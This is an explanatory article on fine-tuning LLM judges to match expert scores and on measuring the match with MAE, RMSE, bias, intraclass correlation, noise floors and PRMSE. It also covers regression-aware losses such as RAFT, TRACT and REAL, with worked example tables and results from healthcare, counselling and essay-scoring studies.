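# Fine-tuning an evaluator model to match expert scores, and measuring the match with MAE, RMSE and intraclass correlation

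## What it means for an automated scorer to agree with experts

An evaluator model, commonly called an "LLM judge", is a large language model (LLM) that scores the output of other systems in one field, such as public health or counselling, as that field's experts would. It takes in a question, an answer and a set of written criteria, and returns a number, often with a sentence or two of justification. Its scores are useful only so far as they match the ones experts would give, so researchers collect expert scores for a sample of answers and measure how closely the evaluator reproduces them. They usually call this match "agreement", but the term covers several properties, and an evaluator can have some of them without the others.

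The main reason to want an automated evaluator is that expert time is expensive. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a clinician needed about 600 seconds to score one machine-written summary of patient records, while the best language model needed 22 seconds and cost about five cents. The difference matters most on large benchmarks. *From Knowledge to Inference* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public health benchmark with 27,511 test questions. If a specialist took ten minutes per answer, scoring one system would take about 4,600 hours, more than two years of full-time work, and the paper's main results cover nineteen systems.

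The simplest way to make an evaluator is to write the scoring instructions into a general model's prompt. This leaves the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on answers that already have scores, which shifts the weights towards the desired standard. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on labels that came mostly from a larger language model, with experts reviewing the disputed cases. Given identical prompts, the original Qwen3-8B differed from the expert scores by 1.73 points on average on a ten-point scale, and the fine-tuned version by 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, prompted but not fine-tuned, differed by 1.44.

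Fine-tuning may only bring a small model level with a good general one, and sometimes it does less. Croxford and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B and raised its intraclass correlation with physicians (a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when the scores match perfectly) from 0.332 to 0.560. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.818 with just a prompt containing five worked examples. A small model still has the practical advantage that an organisation can run it on its own machines. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested only open-weight models on German hospital texts because European data protection law restricts sending patient information to outside commercial servers. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" differently,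 to mean adjusting the prompts and rating scales of judges that score summaries of patient records, without training any weights.

Automated scoring is decades older than language models. In 1966 Project Essay Grade used linear regression to predict human raters' marks from essay features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems such as e-rater added grammar and discourse features, and their scores correlated with human ones above 0.70 in standardised tests, according to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026). Researchers then fine-tuned neural networks such as BERT on marked essays. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they began giving the marking criteria to general models with no task-specific training. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li,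 Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies of this last approach and found agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

### The rater table

Nearly every measure of agreement is calculated from a table in which each row is a scored item (an answer, dialogue or document) and each column is a rater. The evaluator has its own column, like any other rater. The scores below are invented ratings of the accuracy of five answers on a 0–10 scale.

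| Item | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Reference score | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Answer 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Answer 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Answer 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Answer 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The reference score is the expert score that the evaluator's score is compared with. Here it is the mean of three experts' scores. Croxford and colleagues instead took the median of seven raters' scores, while Borisov and colleagues had three radiologists agree on a single score for each summary.

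A dimension is a quality that raters score separately, such as accuracy. The rubric is the written guide that names the dimensions and describes what each score means. Yan and colleagues' rubric has six: accuracy, reasoning, completeness, alignment with scientific consensus, terminology and insight. Each dimension has its own table of scores, and an evaluator can do well on one and fail on another. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a test on 100 public health answers, the evaluator matched human reviewers reasonably well on faithfulness, but its agreement with them on factual consistency was close to chance. An average over dimensions would have hidden the failure on factual consistency, which is arguably the more important quality.

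Most rubrics use a 1–5 or a 0–10 scale. A one-point error is a quarter of the range on the first and a tenth on the second, so raw errors from different scales are not comparable. Rescaling does not fully solve this, because a model may use the two scales differently. Borisov and colleagues had one judge score the completeness of the same summary on four scales. It gave 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7, and 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults each time.

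### Four questions about the evaluator's column

In the table, the evaluator misses the reference by one point on four answers and matches it on the fifth, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.8. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is a similar measure that gives large misses extra weight. Whether 0.8 is good depends on how much experts differ from each other, and here Experts A and B differ by one point on average. Pakull and colleagues make this sort of comparison with a threshold derived from their human raters. On summaries of clinical reports, the threshold was 0.53, and every judge did significantly worse. On nursing summaries, it was 0.82, and most judges were statistically indistinguishable from it.

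Bias, the average signed gap between the evaluator's scores and the experts', shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall. The evaluator's gaps in the table are +1, −1, +1, −1 and 0, so its bias is 0. Suppose another evaluator gave 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Its average error would be 1 point, hardly worse than 0.8, but every score would be a point too low, giving a bias of −1. A steady bias is one of the least harmful faults in an evaluator, since adding the same amount to every score removes it. Real biases are often less steady. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), two judges of fluency scored 0.50 and 0.72 points below the human annotators on average, and the gap depended on the language of the text. A single correction would leave scores too low in some languages and too high in others.

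An evaluator's scores should also separate good items from bad as the experts' scores do. Suppose five fairly similar answers have reference scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, and an evaluator gives them all 7. Its mean absolute error is 0.4, half that of the evaluator in the table, and its bias is zero, but it is useless because it gives the best and worst answers the same score. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, is exactly 0 for these figures. A milder form of this problem may be common. Pakull and colleagues found that judges' scores departed most from the spread of human scores on the items where the humans agreed most, which they consider consistent with judges drifting towards the average.

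Ordinary correlation also reflects how well the evaluator separates better answers from worse ones, but it ignores any constant offset. An evaluator that scores every answer one point lower than the experts do still has a correlation of 1 with them. One form of the ICC ignores such an offset and another counts it as disagreement, so a reported ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which form was used.

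Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so an evaluator can give the same answer a different score on a second run. An evaluator that scores Answer 3 three times and returns 7, 7, 7 is easier to rely on than one that returns 5, 7, 9, although both average 7. The rater table doesn't show this variation because it holds a single run. Researchers measure it by scoring each item repeatedly and recording the spread, or the share of items whose score never changes. Yan and colleagues' fine-tuned evaluator and GPT-5 mini had almost the same error against experts, but over ten runs, scores stayed identical in 55% of cases for the fine-tuned evaluator and 31% for GPT-5 mini. Consistent scores can still be wrong, since an evaluator that always returns 2 for Answer 3 is four points off every time.

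Which of these matters most depends on how the scores are used. If a team only wants to know whether version B of a chatbot beats version A, an evaluator that scores both a point too low is good enough, provided it separates good answers from bad. But if answers must score at least 7 before patients see them, that evaluator would block acceptable answers, and a lenient one would let poor answers through. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose developers used judge scores to compare versions during development and relied on clinicians for the final assessment of safety-critical behaviour.

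### How common LLM judges are in healthcare

Healthcare has taken up LLM judges quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases and found 134 eligible studies: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Fine-tuning is still uncommon, appearing in 10 of the studies, while prompting appears in 132.

Far fewer studies test automated judges against experts than use them. The review found 13 studies that reported correlations between judge and expert scores, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Correlations tend to be lower for open-ended counselling and higher for structured tasks such as scoring clinical skills. A linear correlation of 0.69 means that the judge's scores account for a little under half of the variation in the experts' scores. Correlation also measures only how well the judge separates better responses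 from worse ones, so a judge could score every response two points too high and still have the same correlation.

Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of expert reference as on the choice of judge. In one study that Li and colleagues cover, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first standard is easier to meet because a match with any expert counts. Agreement can be much higher when the task is narrow and the categories are explicit. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and matched the physician reference in 93.1% of cases, with no overall bias towards leniency or severity.

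### Agreement and correctness

MAE, RMSE and intraclass correlation all take the experts' scores as given, so none of them can show whether the experts are wrong. Suppose three clinicians trained under a dosing guideline that has since changed, and all three give 9 to an answer that recommends the old dose. An evaluator that also gives 9 has an error of zero on that item, even though the answer is wrong. An evaluator that gives 3 because it has learned the new guideline has an error of six points, and fine-tuning it on the experts' scores would train it to rate the outdated answer highly.

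An evaluator can also agree with people for poor reasons. Project Essay Grade predicted human marks partly from word count, although length doesn't make an essay good. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A model that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes. Any judge's agreement with those voters may come partly from the same shortcuts, which fail when an answer is long and tidy but false.

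Adding more LLM judges gives only weak protection against scoring errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, LLM judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second judge would often have repeated the first one's mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators scored analyses of European human rights cases for comprehensiveness. The judges agreed with each other far more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale), but each judge correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the judges consistently followed a pattern of their own. That is probably right, though the humans agreed so little that their average was noisy,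 and no judge could have correlated strongly with it.

An evaluator can be right when it disagrees with the reference it is measured against. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, an LLM judge and an automatic text matcher disagreed on 2,682 answers. One of the researchers reviewed 150 of these by hand and found the judge right in 91.3%. The matcher had mishandled synonyms and formatting. Any error figure computed against the matcher would have counted the judge's correct decisions in these cases as mistakes.

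## Collecting expert scores to train and test against

Some expert scores are used to train the evaluator and the rest to test it. Errors in the training scores can make the evaluator worse. Errors in the test scores are harder to notice, because the agreement figure still looks precise even though it misstates how good the evaluator is.

### Rubric, anchors and scale

If an evaluator and an expert apply different criteria, their scores measure different things. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of automatic scores with experts' scores for reports that language models wrote on problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling. One set came from a generic rubric, with headings such as problem analysis and modelling rigour. The other came from a problem-specific rubric, for which a language model split each problem into subtasks and drafted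 checkable conditions for every stage of the work, which experts then corrected. The intraclass correlation with the experts' scores was 0.012 for the generic rubric and 0.673 for the problem-specific one. Most of the generic scores fell between about 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, even for reports with clear faults.

The comparison favors the specific rubric, because the experts (medal-winning students) scored on the same specific criteria. It is good evidence that experts and evaluator need a common rubric, but weaker evidence that a specific rubric would beat a generic one if experts and evaluator shared the same rubric in each case.

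Anchors are the descriptions attached to points on the scale. If the anchor for 5 is just "excellent", each expert has to decide what excellence requires. An anchor such as "Gives the correct dose and names the main contraindication" leaves much less to decide and gives the evaluator something definite to learn.

The range of the scale also affects agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. Every student scored every item on every scale, with about a week or more between scales to make earlier scores harder to recall. Every scale allowed fractions, so the scales differed only in range. The researchers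 compared the students' mean score for each item with the models' mean score.

| Scale | Human–LLM ICC | MAE as a share of the range | MAE in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 1.22 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 11.5 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10. With 150 items, an ICC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the small lead of 0–5 over 0–100 could easily be chance. Its larger lead over 0–10 is less likely to be chance. The ranking also changed with the task. The 0–100 scale was best for sentence similarity (0.928, against 0.905 on 0–5), and 0–10 was best for chatbot answers (0.570, against 0.517).

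These results may not carry over to a typical expert study. The raters were not specialists, and most rubrics use whole numbers, which would leave only six possible scores on a 0–5 scale. Scores averaged over twelve people and over six models also agree with each other better than a single evaluator agrees with the same people. The best single model, GPT-4o, reached 0.816 on 0–5. The study supports choosing 0–5 when there is no other reason to prefer a scale, but it hardly justifies discarding existing scores on another scale.

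Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on three scales to a common range and checked whether they matched, using the intraclass correlation (ICC). An ICC of 1 would mean that the scale made no difference. The average was 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for chatbot answers. This is a reason to have the experts and the evaluator use the same scale from the start, rather than rescale their scores afterwards.

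### Choosing raters and assigning items

The raters should have the expertise that the evaluator is supposed to imitate. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) collected practice consultations in which medical students played both doctor and patient. The researchers checked their LLM judge against six annotators without medical training. Such annotators can judge whether a dialogue sounds natural or tick items off a clinician's checklist, but they are unlikely to notice a clinical error that the checklist doesn't cover.

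Experts and non-experts can also judge the same work differently. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked both groups to score 21 AI-written analyses on a seven-point scale. Each analysis aimed to find a set of genes that predicts how lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy, and some of the AI systems had a package of research instructions and analysis tools. For the model Kimi K2.6, non-experts scored the analyses made with the package 1.68 points higher than the one made without it, while experts saw no difference. That comparison covers only three analyses, but it is plausible, as Yao and colleagues suggest, that the package made the work better organised without fixing the problems that experts look for.

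Experts may also need training in the rubric. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) recruited fifteen counselling experts to score 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years' experience. Most of the rubric came from a standard manual for rating motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Raters in earlier studies trained for 39 to 40 hours to use that manual, and their agreement on some dimensions was still only fair. Kiuchi and colleagues skipped the training and instead averaged eight to ten separate ratings for each session, compared with two expert ratings per analysis in the biomarker study.

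Blinding keeps an expert's opinion of a system, or knowledge of the evaluator's score, from influencing the rating. Kiuchi and colleagues labelled their three AI counsellors Moon, Star and Sun and showed them in random order, but each label stood for the same counsellor throughout. Experts scored between three and four sets of sessions on average, so some could have learned that Star, which worked from a one-line instruction, was usually the weakest, and come to expect less of it. Using new labels for each set would have prevented this.

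In a fully crossed design, every rater scores every item, as in Li and colleagues' study, so a harsh rater lowers every item's average by the same amount without changing their order. Full crossing is expensive. Kiuchi's experts chose their own workloads and supplied 162 of the 270 possible ratings on each dimension. Each expert who took on a client profile scored all three counsellors with that client, so comparisons between counsellors are fair, but comparisons between clients are less reliable. If the harsher experts happened to take the younger clients, those sessions would get lower scores than they deserved. When full crossing is too expensive, assigning raters to items at random at least turns differences in harshness into random error, which is easier to correct for.

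### Keeping related items on one side of the split

Test items should not be closely related to training items. Bonzi and colleagues' 240 recorded dialogues involve 99 students and only 23 exam scenarios, or about ten dialogues per scenario. If a team split such dialogues at random, nearly every scenario would appear in both the training and test sets. The evaluator could then do well by memorizing what good consultations in those scenarios contain. Holding out every dialogue from, say, five scenarios would show how well it scores dialogues from new ones. Students recur too, so a stricter split would also keep each student in only one set, though this would mean discarding some dialogues.

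All the ratings of one item also belong in the same split. If Expert A's score for an answer is in the training set and Expert B's is in the test set, the evaluator is tested on an answer it was trained on.

Random rating errors matter less in training than in testing. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment on scoring spoken language, in which training on perfect scores gave no advantage over training on noisier ones, but the choice of test set greatly changed the measured performance. A team with few expert hours may therefore do best to collect one score for each training item and several for each test item. It should still divide the training items among several experts, because an evaluator trained on one person's scores will learn that person's habits.

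### The noise floor

Expert disagreement limits how small an evaluator's measured error can be. Suppose each answer has a true score, meaning the average that an unlimited number of experts would give it. Each expert's score is the true score plus a random error with mean zero and variance *v*. If the errors are independent, the average of *m* experts has an error variance of *v*/*m*. A perfect evaluator always returns the true score, but researchers can only compare it with the experts' average, so its expected mean squared error (MSE) is

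expected MSE = *v* / *m*

If the standard deviation of a single expert's error is 0.8, then *v* is 0.64. With three experts, the expected MSE is 0.64 / 3 = 0.213. Its square root, 0.46, is the lowest RMSE any evaluator can be expected to reach against that reference. The lowest expected RMSE is 0.80 with one expert and 0.27 with nine.

An evaluator's own error adds to the floor. If an evaluator has an RMSE of 0.70 against the average of those three experts, its MSE is 0.49, of which about 0.21 is the experts' noise. The remaining 0.28 is the evaluator's error, which corresponds to an RMSE of 0.53 against the true scores.

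To estimate *v*, a team takes the items with more than one expert score, calculates the variance of the scores within each item, and averages the results. In the rater table in the previous section, the three experts' scores have variances of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so *v* is about 0.8 and the RMSE floor is 0.52. The evaluator's RMSE in that table is 0.89, so about a third of its squared error comes from the experts. Five items are far too few for a reliable estimate.

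The calculation applies only to independent errors. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the experts share, such as the outdated dose in the previous section.

### How reliable a panel's average is

The same reasoning shows how much an extra rater improves the reference scores. Let *r* be the ICC of a single rating. Averaging *m* ratings shrinks the error variance but leaves the real differences between items unchanged, so the ICC rises to

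*r*ₘ = *m r* / (1 + (*m* − 1) *r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table applies it to Kiuchi and colleagues' panel. "Change talk" is what clients say in favour of changing, and "sustain talk" is what they say in favour of staying the same.

| Dimension | One rating (reported) | 15 ratings (reported) | 15 ratings (formula) | 9 ratings (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
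| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

No session received ratings from all fifteen experts, and Kiuchi and colleagues warn that the reported 15-rater figures do not estimate the reliability of the averages they used. The median session had nine ratings, so the last column gives a better estimate, though still a rough one. The 95% interval for the single-rater ICC on change talk runs from 0.10 to 0.39, which implies a reliability between 0.50 and 0.85 for a nine-rating average.

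These figures also limit the correlation an evaluator can achieve. A perfect evaluator's expected correlation with the panel's average is the square root of the average's reliability. That is 0.83 at a reliability of 0.69, but only 0.47 for softening sustain talk. Someone who saw a correlation of 0.45 on that dimension might reject an almost perfect evaluator.

Even careful raters get a low ICC when the items barely differ, which may explain the 0.03. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so the counsellors had few chances to respond to sustain talk well or badly. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take about 130 ratings per session on this dimension, against 16 on change talk. Writing more argumentative clients would be much easier than collecting that many ratings. When sessions differ this little, an evaluator's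 average bias is easier to measure than its ability to rank them, because random errors largely cancel over 162 ratings. All four LLM evaluators in the study scored this dimension well above the panel.

In the biomarker study, the experts' scores hardly separated the items. Two blinded experts rated the overall quality of all 21 analyses. Those made with the skill package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points, while the two experts differed by an average of 0.67 points per analysis. Their single-rating ICC was −0.15, which means the scores showed no detectable reliability. An ICC falls below zero when the items' average scores differ less than expected from the experts' disagreements alone.

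Yao and colleagues, who work for the company behind the skill package, call the result exploratory. The benefit of 0.39 points could be real despite the disagreement of 0.67, since averaging over many analyses removes some of the noise. The 95% interval for the benefit, −0.04 to 0.90, is a better guide. The scores would still be nearly useless for building an evaluator, because training on them would mostly teach it noise and even a perfect evaluator would correlate only weakly with them.

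### Correcting for rater noise

Essay-scoring researchers have a measure that takes the noise out of the comparison. Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of variance in the true scores that the automated scores account for:

PRMSE = 1 − (MSE against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

Nobody can observe the true scores, but we can estimate both quantities by subtracting the experts' error variance, as in the noise-floor example. The evaluator's own MSE in that example was 0.28, so its PRMSE is 0.72 if the true scores have a variance of 1. The same evaluator's R², the uncorrected version of this measure, would be 0.60 against the average of three experts and 0.44 against a single expert.

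Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses, for which they knew the true scores. They compared one automated system with pairs of simulated raters who agreed with each other to different degrees. R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, near the correct value of 0.80. PRMSE also ranked systems correctly when each had been tested against different raters, which the uncorrected measures often failed to do.

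The correction needs a lot of data. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which applies PRMSE to AI graders of school work, notes that PRMSE requires more than one human score per response. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses with two scores each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With 100 such responses and raters who agreed poorly, some of their estimates were around 1.6, although a share can't exceed 1. Kiuchi's 18 sessions and Yao's 21 analyses are far below these numbers. A small team can still do the subtraction, but the result will be a rough guide. Casabianca also writes in *PRMSE for Automated Scores* that the field has no widely accepted minimum PRMSE for putting a system into use.

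PRMSE also assumes that rating errors are unrelated to an item's true score, which may be wrong for quality ratings. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found that experts rating machine-written summaries agreed more at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Loukina and colleagues leave open how well PRMSE works when some items are harder to rate than others.

Noise in human labels can also make an evaluator look better than it is when researchers use agreement between people as the yardstick. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on about 10,000 sentence pairs with five human labels each. Over all pairs, the model's chance-corrected agreement with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 between people. But on the clearest cases, the 58% of pairs where all five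 people chose the same label, the model chose a different one 11% of the time. On the most disputed 16% of pairs, the model's agreement with the majority was 0.37, while people's agreement with each other was 0.04.

Such comparisons unfairly favour the model, because a majority or an average is less noisy than one person's score. On the counselling panel, two experts' scores for change talk would correlate at about 0.20. An evaluator whose correlation with the true scores was only 0.50 would correlate at about 0.42 with the average of nine experts, so it would seem twice as good as a person.

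Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. For example, when Mistral Large 2 scored summaries for coherence, its agreement with the experts' median score was 0.49 overall, but only 0.35 on the 12% of summaries where the experts were unanimous.

Experts may disagree about qualities such as empathy because their opinions really differ, and an average score can then misrepresent them. For such cases, Elangovan and colleagues propose binned Jensen–Shannon divergence. It groups items by their median human score, then compares the distributions of human and machine scores in each group. A value of 0 means the two distributions are identical. Charts of the same groups showed that Mistral gave no summary a 1 and almost none a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of them. Because the measure pools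 items, it can miss a single answer that every expert scores 1 and the evaluator scores 4. Elangovan and colleagues therefore suggest using it together with the results for unanimous items, where such a gap is most likely to be the evaluator's mistake.

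## Fine-tuning the evaluator

Fine-tuning measures how wrong the model's output is on a scored example, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The formula that measures the error is called the loss. The standard loss for language models was designed for text and treats a score like any other word. Several recent papers replace it with a loss that treats scores as numbers.

### Learning to write scores and reasons

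A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt (the question, the answer and the rubric) with a target text, such as "The dose is right, but the answer omits the main contraindication. Score: 8". The loss for each target token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the sum of these losses over the target text is the cross-entropy.

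Suppose the expert gave an 8 and two evaluators each put a probability of 0.6 on that score. Evaluator A puts the remaining 0.4 on 7, and Evaluator B puts it on 2.

| | Probability of 8 | Remaining probability | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Average miss when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 0.6 | 0.4 on 7 | 0.51 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Evaluator B | 0.6 | 0.4 on 2 | 0.51 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

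A is the better evaluator, but both have a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 because the formula contains only the probability of the correct token. Putting probability on 7 therefore adds as much to the loss as putting the same probability on 2.

This matters less as the training set grows. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest cross-entropy is the one whose probabilities match how often experts give each score, so it would give 7 a higher probability than 2 because experts choose 7 more often. Models also learn in their original training that 7 is close to 8. But an evaluator trained on a few thousand answers gets no direct signal that some mistakes are worse than others.

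A second problem is that written reasons can dominate the loss. If the reason takes 60 tokens and the score takes one, the score contributes one of 61 terms. Training can then improve the reasons a great deal but the accuracy of the scores very little.

### Training on numerical distance

One alternative is a regression head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a single number. Training can then minimise the squared gap between that number and the expert's score. *RELISH* (2026) proposes such a head. A head can return any value, such as 7.3, but it does not produce a written reason, so reviewers have less information to help them check a score that looks wrong.

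Another option keeps the ordinary model and changes how its score is read. Instead of taking the most likely score, it takes the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

expected score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

Here *p*(*k*) is the probability of score *k*. The method, regression-aware inference (RAIL), needs no further training but requires access to the probabilities. Averaging several sampled outputs approximates the result, and *RELISH* uses 16 samples when it tests RAIL for comparison.

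The best way to turn an evaluator's probabilities into a single score depends on the error measure. Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 0.45 to a score of 8, 0.35 to 7 and 0.20 to 2. The most likely score, 8, has the best chance of being an exact match. The median, 7, minimises the expected absolute error, and the mean, 6.45, minimises the expected squared error. A team that will judge its evaluator by MAE therefore has some reason to prefer the median, although most work on this subject uses the mean.

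Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Michal Lukasik and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts the expected score into the loss:

loss = (expected score − expert score)²

In the first example, Evaluator A now has a loss of 0.16 and Evaluator B a loss of 5.76. Because the expected score depends smoothly on the probabilities, training can reduce this loss by moving probability from distant scores to nearer ones.

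Squared error on the expected score also has a flaw, because it ignores how the evaluator spreads its probability across scores. If the expert score is 8, an evaluator that puts half its probability on 6 and half on 10 has an expected score of 8 and a loss of zero, although it would never output an 8. Later methods therefore usually add some cross-entropy back into the loss.

Squared error also pushes scores towards the middle, because it favours a score near the average when the evaluator is uncertain. If the best possible predictions explain half of the variance in the experts' scores, their standard deviation is only 71% of the experts'. Correlation doesn't penalise this compression, but if only answers scoring 9 or more could be published, too few would pass. In an extreme case, Yan and colleagues' rubric allows only 0 or 10 for accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so an evaluator that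 gave each score equal probability would have an expected score of 5, which the rubric doesn't allow.

With a ten-point scale, some models split the score 10 into two tokens, "1" and "0", so the probability of the token "1" covers both the worst score and the best. Rescaling the scores to 0–9 for training and converting them back afterwards avoids this problem.

### Adding reasons

RAFT produces a score directly, but models often judge better when they first write out an analysis. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) combined the two by adding the squared error of the expected score to the cross-entropy loss on the analysis and score. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 100,000 examples with scores and analyses from GPT-4. The table shows the average correlation with the reference scores on four benchmarks of chatbot answers.

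| Training | Analysis before the score | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Most likely | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | Trained on GPT-4's | Most likely | 0.557 |
| RAFT | None | Expected | 0.623 |
| Cross-entropy plus squared error | Trained on GPT-4's | Expected | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | Trained on a fine-tuned Mistral's | Most likely | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Trained on a fine-tuned Mistral's | Expected | 0.617 |
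| TRACT (cross-entropy plus squared error) | Trained on a fine-tuned Mistral's | Expected | 0.650 |

RAFT without analyses performed better than ordinary training with them. Simply adding GPT-4's analyses to the squared-error loss made the result worse (0.556), because the evaluator learned to score from GPT-4's analyses but had to write its own in use. On the training data, its RMSE was 0.12 when it was given GPT-4's analysis and 0.63 when it wrote its own.

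TRACT deals with this by training twice. The first model learns from GPT-4's analyses and then writes a new analysis of every training answer. The researchers discard its scores, pair the new analyses with the original scores, and train a fresh copy of Mistral on the result. That copy's RMSE was 0.45 with either kind of analysis. The same mismatch would probably arise with analyses written by human experts, since a small model is unlikely to reproduce their reasoning exactly.

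Most of the gain over ordinary training may come from how the score is read from the model's output. The fifth and sixth rows use the same training, but switching from the most likely score to the expected score raises the correlation by 0.096. Adding squared error to the training raises it by another 0.033. Other models have gained much less from using the expected score. The average correlation rose from 0.591 to 0.607 for Prometheus 2, an earlier open evaluator, and from 0.436 to 0.437 for an untrained Qwen3-8B. The expected score is still worth trying before any retraining, because it takes almost no extra work.

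### Rewarding closeness

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate one analysis per answer, whether or not that analysis leads to an accurate score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several analyses per answer, each analysis receives a reward, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for matching the expert's score and 0 otherwise, which again treats 7 and 2 as equally wrong when the expert gave an 8.

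In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the match-or-nothing reward with one based on the distance between the written score and the expert's, using a Mistral-7B model already trained with TRACT. The average correlation rose only from 0.632 to 0.634, compared with 0.641 for the match-or-nothing reward. They think this is because a well-trained evaluator writes the same score after most of its analyses. Those analyses then get the same reward, so training can't favor some over others.

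REAL instead bases the reward on the expected score. Suppose the expert gave an 8 and the evaluator writes two analyses. After the first, it puts 0.9 on 8 and 0.1 on 7, for an expected score of 7.9. After the second, it puts 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 3, for an expected score of 6. If it writes the most likely score, 8, both times, a reward based on the written score is the same for both analyses. When the reward is the negative squared error of the expected score, the first analysis gets −0.01 and the second gets −4, so training favours the first.

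The reward also includes the log probability of the correct score, which fixes the blind spot described above. Because this reward depends on the weights being trained, each update has two parts. The first makes analyses with above-average rewards more likely. The second directly corrects the score probabilities that follow each analysis, much as TRACT does.

On benchmarks scored from 1 to 5, REAL raised the Mistral model's average correlation from 0.632 to 0.679 and lowered its MAE from 0.813 to 0.697 and its RMSE from 1.103 to 0.968. TRACT reached a correlation of 0.650 in its original paper, so the improvement in correlation could be closer to 0.03 than 0.05. The entire improvement in correlation came from the three benchmarks that differ from the training data. On the one that resembles the training data, the correlation fell from 0.939 to 0.932. With the larger Qwen3-32B, REAL reached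 a correlation of 0.710, compared with 0.626 for supervised regression-aware training.

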